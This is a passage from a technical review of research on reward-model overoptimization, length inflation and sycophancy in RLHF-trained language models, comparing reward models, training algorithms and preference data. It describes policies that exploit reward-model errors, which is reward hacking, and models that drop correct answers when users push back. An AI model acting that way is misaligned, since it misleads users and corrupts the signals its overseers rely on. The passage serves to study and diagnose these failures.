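The KL term is there because a policy can't concentrate on the best answers without moving away from where it started. The other term is there because the data cover a limited number of answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data give no information about the rest. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is about 13.3, so increasing the KL beyond 13.3 no longer raises the limit. Ten times as much data would raise the limit by only 8%.

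The assumption of independent quality is unrealistic, because real reward models can learn about one answer from similar ones. Still, the predicted growth with data closely matched the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and driving reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Under the paper's simplified assumptions, the limit applies to every reward model trained on the same comparisons, so swapping one for another can't raise it. The limit explains why improvement would stop, but the proof doesn't imply that quality would fall.

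### Separating one reward model's errors from shared ones

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) ran the split-data experiment described earlier with policies and scoring reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Among the reward models used to train the policies, larger ones were more robust.

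Such a split can't expose a habit that the raters encouraged, and the same project provides a likely example. Some early policies overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, such as by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. When collecting data on harmful requests, the researchers had asked raters to choose the *more harmful* answer, so that the conversation would continue from it. The comparisons therefore taught reward models what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. A reward model trained on either half would probably have had the same gap. Training on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

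How far two reward models diverge also depends on the dataset. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) repeated the split between selecting and scoring models with best-of-n. On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the two models diverged only slightly, and only at higher n. On SHP, which comes from Reddit votes, ordinary preference models diverged substantially from about n = 4 onward.

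Ensembles can use disagreement between reward models during optimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) compares three ways of combining the models' scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for variance from the mean. It again uses a gold reward model to evaluate the results.

Suppose four of five reward models correctly give a bad answer 0, the fifth gives it 5, and all five give a decent answer 0.8. The bad answer has the higher mean, 1.0 to 0.8, but the decent answer has the higher minimum, 0.8 to 0. Subtracting 0.5 times the variance from the mean also ranks the decent answer first, because the bad answer's scores have a variance of 4, which lowers its result to 1 − 2 = −1, while the decent answer's scores don't vary and its result stays at 0.8.

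If all five reward models score the bad answer 5, every rule selects it. The cautious rules protect against errors that only some models make, so overoptimization that persists under them probably comes from shared errors. These rules also give a low combined score to a good answer that one reward model underrates.

### Swapping the reward model under a gold judge

A more direct test is to train the same starting policy with different reward models. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, built two reward models from the same 3-billion-parameter base model and the same data. One used the standard Bradley-Terry loss, and the other added a penalty on the square of the average score in each training batch. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each and tracked its gold score using ArmoRM, a published reward model.

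With both reward models, the score being optimized rose throughout training. The gold score stalled in the second half of training with the standard reward model but kept rising with the penalized one. The preference data and starting policy therefore did not make a stall at that point inevitable, though the gold score might still have stalled or fallen later with the penalized reward model.

Hong and colleagues found that reward models also did worse on answers from language models that were absent from the training data. For reward models trained with the standard loss, the rank correlation with the gold scores fell from 0.705 to 0.587. This supports the idea that errors grow as answers become less familiar. Their argument that the penalty restrains extreme scores in particular is less convincing, because the derivative of a squared average is the same for every score in the batch.

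In a test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the penalized reward model wrote answers 40% shorter and won more comparisons than the policy trained with the standard one. The standard reward model was a checkpoint from another team, so the two reward models may have differed in more than the penalty.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a larger set of swaps for story writing. Their reward models were language models that compared two stories and gave a verdict, either immediately or after writing out some reasoning. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes. The reward models that wrote out reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories, but those that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight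 matched comparisons.

When the policy and reward model had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained with the reasoning reward model peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means the gold judge would prefer a story from the peak version to one from step 460 about 85% of the time. The policy trained with the reward model that answered immediately peaked at 961.

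But the gold judge also answers immediately, and it was trained by the same method as the reward models that did better, so it could share some of their errors and overrate the policies trained against them. Raychev and colleagues tried a limited check with a different judge, but it was inconclusive. The choice of reward model clearly changed the measured decline, but it is uncertain whether people would have noticed the same difference.

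### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO trains a policy without a separate reward model, so it would avoid overoptimization if exploiting such a model were the only cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. The researchers trained summarization policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of β, then used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

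For all three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC), the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. When β allowed a large KL, policies often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter policies began to overoptimize almost immediately. Larger policies overoptimized less, and IPO was less prone to it than DPO or SLiC. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fit the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the match is weak evidence of a common mechanism.

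These results don't show that the policy or algorithm is the cause in the sense used so far. Errors in the reward that DPO learns implicitly could produce the fall, and a researcher can't replace that reward without changing the policy. DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, so nothing directly limits how much probability it gives to answers outside them. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the overoptimization to this lack of constraint.

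They also penalized length to test whether it was to blame. This changed the relationship between KL and win rate, but overoptimization still occurred. For policies of a given size, the implicit reward's accuracy at classifying preference pairs had no clear relationship to win rate, so it did not give a useful warning of overoptimization.

### Keeping the reward and changing the policy

The reverse of swapping reward models is to keep one learned reward model fixed and train new policies on it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) did this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using simulations with a known true reward. They first trained a policy and a reward model together, using the policy's behavior for the comparisons. They then froze the reward model and trained new policies from random starting weights.

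In HalfCheetah, a simulation of a running robot, the researchers learned ten reward models for each setting and trained five fresh policies on each model. Giving the original policy more training between rounds of comparisons improved its performance but made the fresh policies perform worse. A skilled policy mostly produces good behavior, so the comparisons probably contained too little of the bad behavior that a fresh policy has to learn to avoid.

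The other simulation was a small two-room world where the agent earned reward by staying in the inside room. Original policies rarely entered the outside room, so the reward models had little data about it and sometimes gave it high scores by accident. With single reward models, some fresh policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned almost nothing. With averages of five reward models, every fresh policy did at least as well as its original.

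Good behavior from one policy is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is sound, because the policy may never have reached the answers that the reward model overrates. The failures might be milder in RLHF, where a new run normally starts from the same fine-tuned language model rather than from random weights.

Newer results are more encouraging, though they also come from simulations. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used preferences to correct faulty reward functions, then trained new policies on the corrected functions with different seeds. The new policies were close to optimal in traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic tasks. The paper still recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair, because a correction may not hold under longer training.

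Training a language model several times from the same starting policy, against one frozen reward model, would show how reliably the runs exploit the same error. If every run ends in the same bad behavior, that combination of reward model and starting policy reliably produces it, but if only one run in five does, the behavior depends largely on chance.

### How strong the case is for each claim

The mildest version of the general claim has the most support. The reward model used to optimize a policy will normally overstate the policy's improvement, because optimization selects outputs the model overrates along with those it correctly rates highly. Actual quality also often falls, and has done so with best-of-n, PPO and methods that use no separate reward model. But this decline doesn't follow mathematically from the reward model being imperfect, and the model's size, data and training loss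 can delay it, perhaps beyond the end of a practical run.

The claim about particular outputs has had less direct testing. Gold-score curves show that the amount of overoptimization depends on the reward model, but they average over many answers, so two policies could follow the same curve while one became vague and the other flattering. The most relevant evidence is the seed experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, where three of five reward models led to frequent lists and all five led to longer summaries. Some failures therefore seem to depend on the reward model, while others are common to all those tested.

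Researchers who already have several overoptimized policies, each trained against a different reward model, could test whether the reward models share errors. They could take the answers that each policy's own reward model overrates relative to the gold score and rescore them with the other reward models. If the others also overrate these answers, the error is shared; otherwise, it is specific to the reward model that trained the policy.

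## Length inflation: reward model, preference data or training algorithm

In the seed experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, summaries grew longer with all five reward models, and averaging the five didn't prevent this. The seed is therefore an unlikely cause, but the preference data, the way reward models learn from it, and the training algorithm all remain possible. The same year, Singhal and colleagues tried to separate these causes by changing one part of the pipeline at a time.

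The experiments used three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, compared by human raters. Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers, labeled by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the prompt for the worse one asked for a flaw such as unhelpfulness. All the policies and reward models were based on Llama-7B, and the policies were trained with PPO.

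### How much of the reward gain was length

PPO raised both reward and length on all three datasets. To see how much of the reward gain depended on length, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward in each group before and after PPO. If a policy had only moved from short answers to long ones, the average within each group would stay the same while the overall average rose. The average gain within groups, weighted by the number of answers in each, is therefore the part of the reward gain that length doesn't explain.

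| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length groups | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate because the lengths before and after PPO barely overlapped, which left few groups to compare. When the researchers tripled the KL coefficient, the lengths stayed closer together and the share rose to 15%, but the total gain was much smaller. The share for Stack is high partly because test answers were limited to 256 tokens. The average was 257, so nearly every answer reached the limit and the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

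The measure also includes the effects of anything that tends to come with length. If longer answers contain more relevant facts and the reward model gives higher scores for them, the gain still counts as an effect of length.

### A reward for nothing but length

The researchers next replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length. With L = 156, the value for WebGPT, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens earn 0.5. As a further comparison, they sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest. The table shows average length and the share of comparisons won against the starting policy, as judged by language models.

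| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| Length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

By this measure, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did no better than a formula that counts tokens. Length alone doesn't explain the wins on WebGPT and RLCD. There, picking the longest of eight samples (last row) gave longer answers than the length-only reward did, but they won only about half the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the policy reaches the target length by writing more descriptively. On Stack, choosing the longest sample was nearly as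 good as training, so longer technical answers either are better or look better to these judges.

Training on the learned reward also made WebGPT answers much longer than the length-only policy's 118 tokens, but the reward model may not have caused all of that growth. The researchers capped answers at 156 tokens during PPO and at 256 in the test. The reward model therefore never scored an answer longer than 156 tokens during PPO, yet the trained policy averaged 230 in the test. Probably most answers hit the 156-token cap during training, so the policy got little practice at ending them. If so, the reward model accounts for growth up to about that cap, and the training setup for much of the rest.

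### Changing PPO and changing the data

Singhal and colleagues then tried to prevent the growth, first by changing PPO and then by changing the reward model's training data. In PPO, they strengthened the KL penalty, rescaled the scores, left overlong answers out of the updates, and added a length penalty.

They changed the data in three ways. Balancing removes pairs until the preferred answer is longer by a given amount as often as it is shorter by the same amount. Random pairing adds pairs in which an answer to the question asked is preferred to an answer to a different question. The third change keeps only the pairs on which an earlier reward model was unsure. The table gives average lengths in tokens, and a dash marks a run without a usable result.

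| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Rescaled scores | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Overlong answers left out | 127 | – | – |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 |
| Balanced data | – | 148 | 82 |
| Random pairs added | 139 | 256 | 112 |
| Only unsure pairs kept | 141 | 244 | 97 |

No change to PPO brought output length back to its starting level. Only the policy trained with the balanced Stack data ended up with shorter outputs than it started with, and the judges preferred it to standard PPO 57% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models are the dominant source of length growth.

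We can't tell from answer lengths alone whether the reward model, the preference data or the training algorithm causes length inflation. On WebGPT, changes to PPO left answers shorter than changes to the data did. But a stronger KL penalty limits every kind of drift from the initial policy, so it can shorten answers regardless of what made them longer.

Two runs are more informative. In the balanced Stack run, the same algorithm and starting policy produced shorter answers once the reward model had learned from different data. In the other run, the researchers trained a reward model on harmlessness comparisons, where a brief refusal is often the better answer. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO with this reward did not lengthen answers. PPO therefore doesn't lengthen answers under every reward, but it could still add some length that these two rewards happened to cancel.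 The researchers didn't test this with a random reward.

### From a slight imbalance to a strong bias

If reward models are the main source, we still need to explain where they get the bias. The labels favored length only slightly, with the longer answer preferred in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet when a reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The correlation was strongest on WebGPT, where the labels favored length least.

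Balancing reduced the correlation to −0.13 on WebGPT, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On Stack, the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy to 61.9%, so that reward model had learned something besides length. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. Length doesn't predict the label in balanced data, so the remaining correlation probably comes from something that accompanies length in the policy's answers. For example, a reply written to be unhelpful may be less detailed, and a reward model that learns to reward detail will score long answers highly.

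Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of "easy" pairs in which the longer answer wins may teach the reward model to favor longer answers everywhere. They trained reward models for five epochs (passes through the data) and recorded, for each pair, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers after the first epoch. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, meaning that the reward model never learned to tell the two answers apart. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives a related explanation: a single score can represent length more easily than a subtler quality such as concision.

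This account is plausible, but the plots would look much the same whatever caused the bias, since a reward model that scores by length will always be most confident when lengths differ. Removing the easy pairs is a better test, and the results are mixed. The correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD.

The correlation was also a poor predictor of how long the policy's answers would become. Adding random pairs on RLCD lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the trained policy wrote longer answers, 112 tokens instead of 94. On Stack, the correlation was near zero, but the trained policy's answers were 55 tokens shorter than the starting policy's. The covariance formula describes the answers a policy writes at the start of training, and PPO may have changed these policies so much that other answers mattered more.

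All of these experiments used one 7-billion-parameter base model. The researchers also trained reward models on the larger Llama-2 13B, but these were only slightly more accurate, and no policies were trained with them. Newer reward models may not have the same length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had reward models choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to grade-school math problems. The correct solution was either concise or padded to at least two or three times the concise length.

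| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did much better when the correct answer was long, while the other four did better when it was short. Length growth may therefore look like an artifact of one reward model or a shared bias depending on whether the comparison mixes older and newer reward models. But padding a solved math problem is different from adding detail to an open-ended answer, so these reward models could still favor length in ordinary conversation.

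### Judges that also favor length

A judge that favors length can rate a policy as improved when its answers have only grown longer. We can't tell from the Stack results above, for example, whether the longest of eight answers won because it was more useful or because the judges favor long answers.

Language models used as judges in the GPT-4 period often favored longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 tended to prefer a long wrong answer to a short right one. One remedy is to estimate statistically how much of a judge's preference comes from length and remove that part. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), doing this to AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge, raised its agreement with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that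 the judge valued length more than people do.

Human votes aren't a neutral standard, though. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in several datasets. In votes from Chatbot Arena, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, a difference of 20%. The difference was 36% in GPT-4's AlpacaEval judgments, but only 13% in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 first rated answers for specific qualities such as honesty and truthfulness. Asking for specific ratings may reduce the bias, as the researchers suggest. But these gaps aren't pure measures of bias, because the datasets contain answers from different models, and stronger models may write answers that are both longer and better.

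### Growth without a learned reward

In reinforcement learning on math problems, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. There is no reward model to favor length, yet answers often grow much longer during training. Researchers have frequently taken this growth as a sign that the model is learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that part of it comes from GRPO's loss function.

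GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, |y|, so each token in a long response gets a weaker penalty or encouragement. For example, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 has a weight of −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, and −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long.

The effects on the lengths of right and wrong answers can cancel. Suppose a group has two right answers with an advantage of 1 and two wrong ones with an advantage of −1, and each pair has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. If all four start out equally likely and each one's probability changes in proportion to its weight, right answers become shorter on average and wrong answers become longer, but the overall average stays the same. The bias should therefore be clearest in the length of wrong answers.

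The corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response length |y|. It also computes the advantage as reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both versions on competition math problems. Length at first rose with reward in both cases, but only with GRPO did it keep rising after reward began to level off. On test problems, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO.

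Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, we can't tell from this comparison which of them lengthened the answers. Dividing by the standard deviation may be responsible for some of the growth. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a number puzzle, with and without that division. Length rose faster and stayed higher when the division was kept. The researchers then trained on positive advantages alone and on negative advantages alone, keeping the division in both cases. Only the run with negative advantages showed the extra growth, so the growth came from penalizing bad answers. One possible reason is that penalizing a finished answer also makes the token that ends it less likely.

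The direct evidence on wrong answers is modest. *R²PO* (2026) measured the length of a model's answers to 100 grade-school math problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Right answers stayed at 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. This increase fits the theory, but it is only 5% and may be based on a small number of wrong answers.

Researchers also disagree about how much the length division matters. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider its effect minor in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly balance, as in the example above. They find a much larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. In the usual setup, this clipping discards more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and among those, the division favors shorter ones.

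To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, with each algorithm and changed nothing else. Answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. This comparison isolates the effect of the algorithm, as swapping reward models isolates the effect of the reward model, and it shows that the loss function can determine the direction of drift. But when they kept GSPO and added a set of math problems that require more complex reasoning, answers grew longer, so how much the algorithm matters depends on which problems the policy trains on.

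The length division may also have affected the PPO experiments. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations of PPO for language models they examined divide by response length, although PPO's published objective does not. One of the five was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used. If their version also divided by length, all their runs had this bias, but the harmlessness run shows that it was not enough to lengthen answers by itself.

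Removing the division also has a drawback. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that if every token has the same weight, long answers count for more in the update. When wrong answers are longer than right ones, the updates that penalize wrong answers outweigh those that reinforce right ones. The paper regards this as a second bias, though the exact gradient of the expected reward requires summing over all tokens.

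### Reasoning that is longer because it helps

Some growth in response length under a correctness reward is legitimate. If a policy solves more problems when it checks its work, training will encourage checking, which makes responses longer.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, measured when longer answers stop improving accuracy. They trained three small models with several methods of controlling length, each at different strengths. Accuracy often rose with length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base was right 24.7% of the time, with answers of about 6,600 tokens. Without any length penalty, answers averaged over 12,000 tokens and accuracy was 19.5%.

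GRPO's division by response length can't explain those extra tokens, because the run without a penalty weighted every token in a group equally. Across many sampled answers to each problem, the most common answer was right more often in the policies that wrote more, even where accuracy on single answers was falling. Longer reasoning also made individual answers vary more. Longer answers might therefore suit a developer who takes a majority vote over many samples, but they would not suit one who shows users a single sample.

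For Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, the policy without a penalty did about as well as the best of the others, or slightly better. A single training run in which length and accuracy both rise therefore isn't enough to tell whether the added length was useful. A much better test is to train the same policy to write less and see whether accuracy falls.

### Length growth in DPO

DPO also lengthens answers. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, it increased average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. PPO increased length more on all three datasets, but the comparison didn't match the two methods' KL divergence.

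The length bias in the preference pairs looks too small to explain how much longer answers become in training. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets. Preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in TL;DR. The trained policies wrote answers about twice as long, well outside the usual range of either dataset, and a smaller β led to longer answers. Most of the growth came early, with answers on the helpfulness and harmlessness data nearly doubling within the first tenth of an epoch.

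To find the cause, Park and colleagues examined DPO's implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio between the trained and starting policies. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. They conclude that the implicit reward has a length bias that appears only on unfamiliar answers, much as an ordinary reward model can extrapolate a preference too far.

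That conclusion may be right, but part of the correlation follows from how the implicit reward is calculated. The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Tokens that the policy writes have a positive log-ratio on average, because that average is a KL divergence. If it averages 0.05 per token, 100-token answers total about 5 and 200-token answers about 10. Longer answers from the policy would therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward even if DPO had no preference for length. The policy didn't write the dataset answers, so they need not show the same pattern, which fits the difference Park and colleagues found.

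A more direct approach is to keep the pairs fixed and change the loss. Park and colleagues added a term that penalizes length and got answers only slightly longer than the starting policy's. At similar lengths, these policies won up to 20% more comparisons than standard DPO. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's loss is sensitive to length because it compares sums over answers with different numbers of tokens, and reports that a modified loss shortened outputs by 10% to 40%. Both results show that the pairs alone don't determine how long the answers become. However, as with the stronger KL penalty in PPO, a change that limits growth in length may not remove its cause. Balancing the pairs by length and then training with the ordinary DPO loss would test how much the data contributes.

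### Changing the reward model and the algorithm together

Most of these experiments change one component and keep the others fixed, so they can miss interactions. *ODIN* (Chen et al., 2024) trained Vicuna-7B with two reward models and two algorithms, PPO and ReMax, a simpler method without a value function. One reward model was ordinary, and the other, also called ODIN, produces two scores from the same internal features. Its training makes the sum of the scores predict the raters' choices, while extra loss terms push one score to correlate with length and the other not to. The policy then trains only on the score that doesn't correlate with length.

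To avoid rewarding policies just for writing more, the researchers plotted GPT-4's judgments against average length and compared the best results at each length. Above about 210 tokens, policies trained with ODIN did better than those trained with the ordinary reward model under both algorithms, even though the latter received extra tuning, including length penalties. Eight college students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the ODIN policies. The benefit therefore wasn't specific to one algorithm or to GPT-4 as judge, although the study with students was small.

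PPO's settings mattered too. With the ordinary reward model, PPO tended to produce longer answers when more of each update relied on responses from an older version of the policy. A tighter clipping range improved judged quality at a given length by about 2.5 points. The study was designed to find the best policy at each length, so it doesn't measure how much of the growth in length came from the reward model and how much from these settings.

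It is also doubtful that ODIN removed the preference for length. One measure of rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But when raters had preferred the shorter answer, ODIN agreed with them only 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that ODIN chose the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for a reward model that agreed with every label.

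The two results are compatible if the correlation pools answers to different prompts, as it seems to. Some prompts call for longer answers than others, so a reward model can show no overall correlation with length and still favor the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Only the preference within a prompt affects the policy, so a correlation meant to predict length growth should compare answers to one prompt at a time.

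### The likely cause in each setting

For PPO with reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons, the reward is the best-supported cause of length inflation. The preference labels usually favor longer answers, and reward models can exaggerate this bias. The inflation therefore comes mostly from a bias that similar reward models share, and it would persist if one were swapped for another. This evidence comes largely from 2023 and 2024 models and may not apply to newer reward models that prefer concise answers, at least in math.

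When a program checks the answers, a preference for length in the reward can't cause length inflation unless the developer has added one. The remaining causes are helpful reasoning and side effects of the loss function, in proportions that vary with the training problems. For DPO, the preference pairs and the loss both seem to contribute, but no experiment described here has varied them independently.

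Current models often go through several of these stages, so it is hard to tell from the finished model alone what made its outputs longer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code written by language models, finds that such code is often longer than necessary. It lists biased reward models and GRPO's length division as plausible reasons, but notes that the research on each did not directly study code quality. A developer with access to the checkpoints could first measure length after each stage of training, then repeat the stage that added the most length with a different reward or loss.

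## Sycophancy: raters, reward models or the model's earlier training

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length, because agreeing with a user is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

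Many studies have used looser definitions. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and point out that researchers haven't checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

### Why counting agreement misleads

Suppose a test has 100 prompts, and the user is right in 70 of them. Before RLHF, a model agrees with 58 of the 70 correct claims and 12 of the 30 false ones. After RLHF, it agrees with 68 correct claims and 8 false ones. Total agreement rises from 70 to 76, but agreement with false claims falls from 40% to 27%. The reward has made this model less sycophantic, but a researcher who counted all agreement would start looking for a reward that favors flattery.

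Preference data can mislead in the same way. If users are mostly right, accurate answers mostly agree with them, so raters who care only about accuracy will appear to prefer agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore use a language model to label each claim a user makes as, for example, valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. The model then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags responses that fail to challenge a claim that needed correcting. On 299 responses that three of the researchers had labeled, it matched the majority label 92% of the time.

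Test prompts designed to contain a false belief don't always contain a clear one. For example, one prompt in Shapira and colleagues' test set asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. A model could reasonably reply that it has no favorite color, but agreeing on blue is hardly a serious failure.

Counting how often a model changes its answer causes a different problem, which Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, address by measuring two quantities. One is the model's lead on a question before the user suggests anything:

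lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer).

The other is the push, which is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

For example, a pretrained model might have a lead of 1 and receive a push of 1.5, so it switches. After further training, its lead might be 4 and the push 3, so it keeps its answer even though the suggestion now moves it twice as far. Yao and colleagues found that training after pretraining typically multiplied the lead by 2 to 20. A model can therefore change its answers less often just because it has become more confident, including when it is wrong.

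### Sycophancy before RLHF

If a policy is already sycophantic when RLHF begins, a sycophantic final model is no evidence that the reward favored agreement. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported early evidence of sycophancy before RLHF. According to Yao and colleagues, it found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. But in 2023, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

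Recent results also conflict. Yao and colleagues cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that pretrained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged, and Gupta and colleagues (2026), who concluded that pretrained models hardly give way.

Some of this conflict seems to come from treating two behaviors as one. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test 13 checkpoints from five lineages of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, someone's claim about the answer appeared before the question, and in the other, the user objected after the model answered.

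Every pretrained model deferred to claims that came before the question and already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers checked ten comparisons of this kind, between different speakers or wordings, across five pairs of pretrained and released models and four datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the effect had the same direction in the pretrained model as in the released one.

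Some of this apparent deference has nothing to do with trusting the speaker, because merely mentioning an option makes a model more likely to choose it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse B, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. A test of deference therefore needs a control that only mentions the option.

By contrast, the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers in conversation when the user replied that the answer didn't seem right and asked whether the model was sure. Every later checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its pretrained model did at the same level of certainty. The released models abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the fifth of questions where they were least certain, and between 6% and 52% on the fifth where they were most certain.

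Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, the later checkpoints switched to the wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. When the same sentence came after the model's answer, they switched on 61% to 100% of them.

The training stage that introduced this habit varied by model. For Tülu-3, the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning gave way most, and DPO then reduced the problem. For OLMo-2, the rate rose with supervised fine-tuning, with DPO, and again in the final model. A researcher who compared only the pretrained and released versions of Tülu-3 might blame preference training for a habit that it had partly corrected.

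Supervised fine-tuning can still carry raters' preferences into a model. Developers often use example answers written by existing models. If one of those models learned from human feedback to give way to users, its answers could pass on the habit. Tülu-3 may have picked up its habit this way, but the experiment didn't test that.

A pretrained model's steadiness in conversation is also hard to interpret, because such a model continues text and may repeat the letter it has already written regardless of the user's objection. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained Llama model switched answers on about half the questions when the user named an alternative. The experiment also measured only single-letter answers and one round of objection, so models that reason before answering could behave differently.

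### What raters prefer

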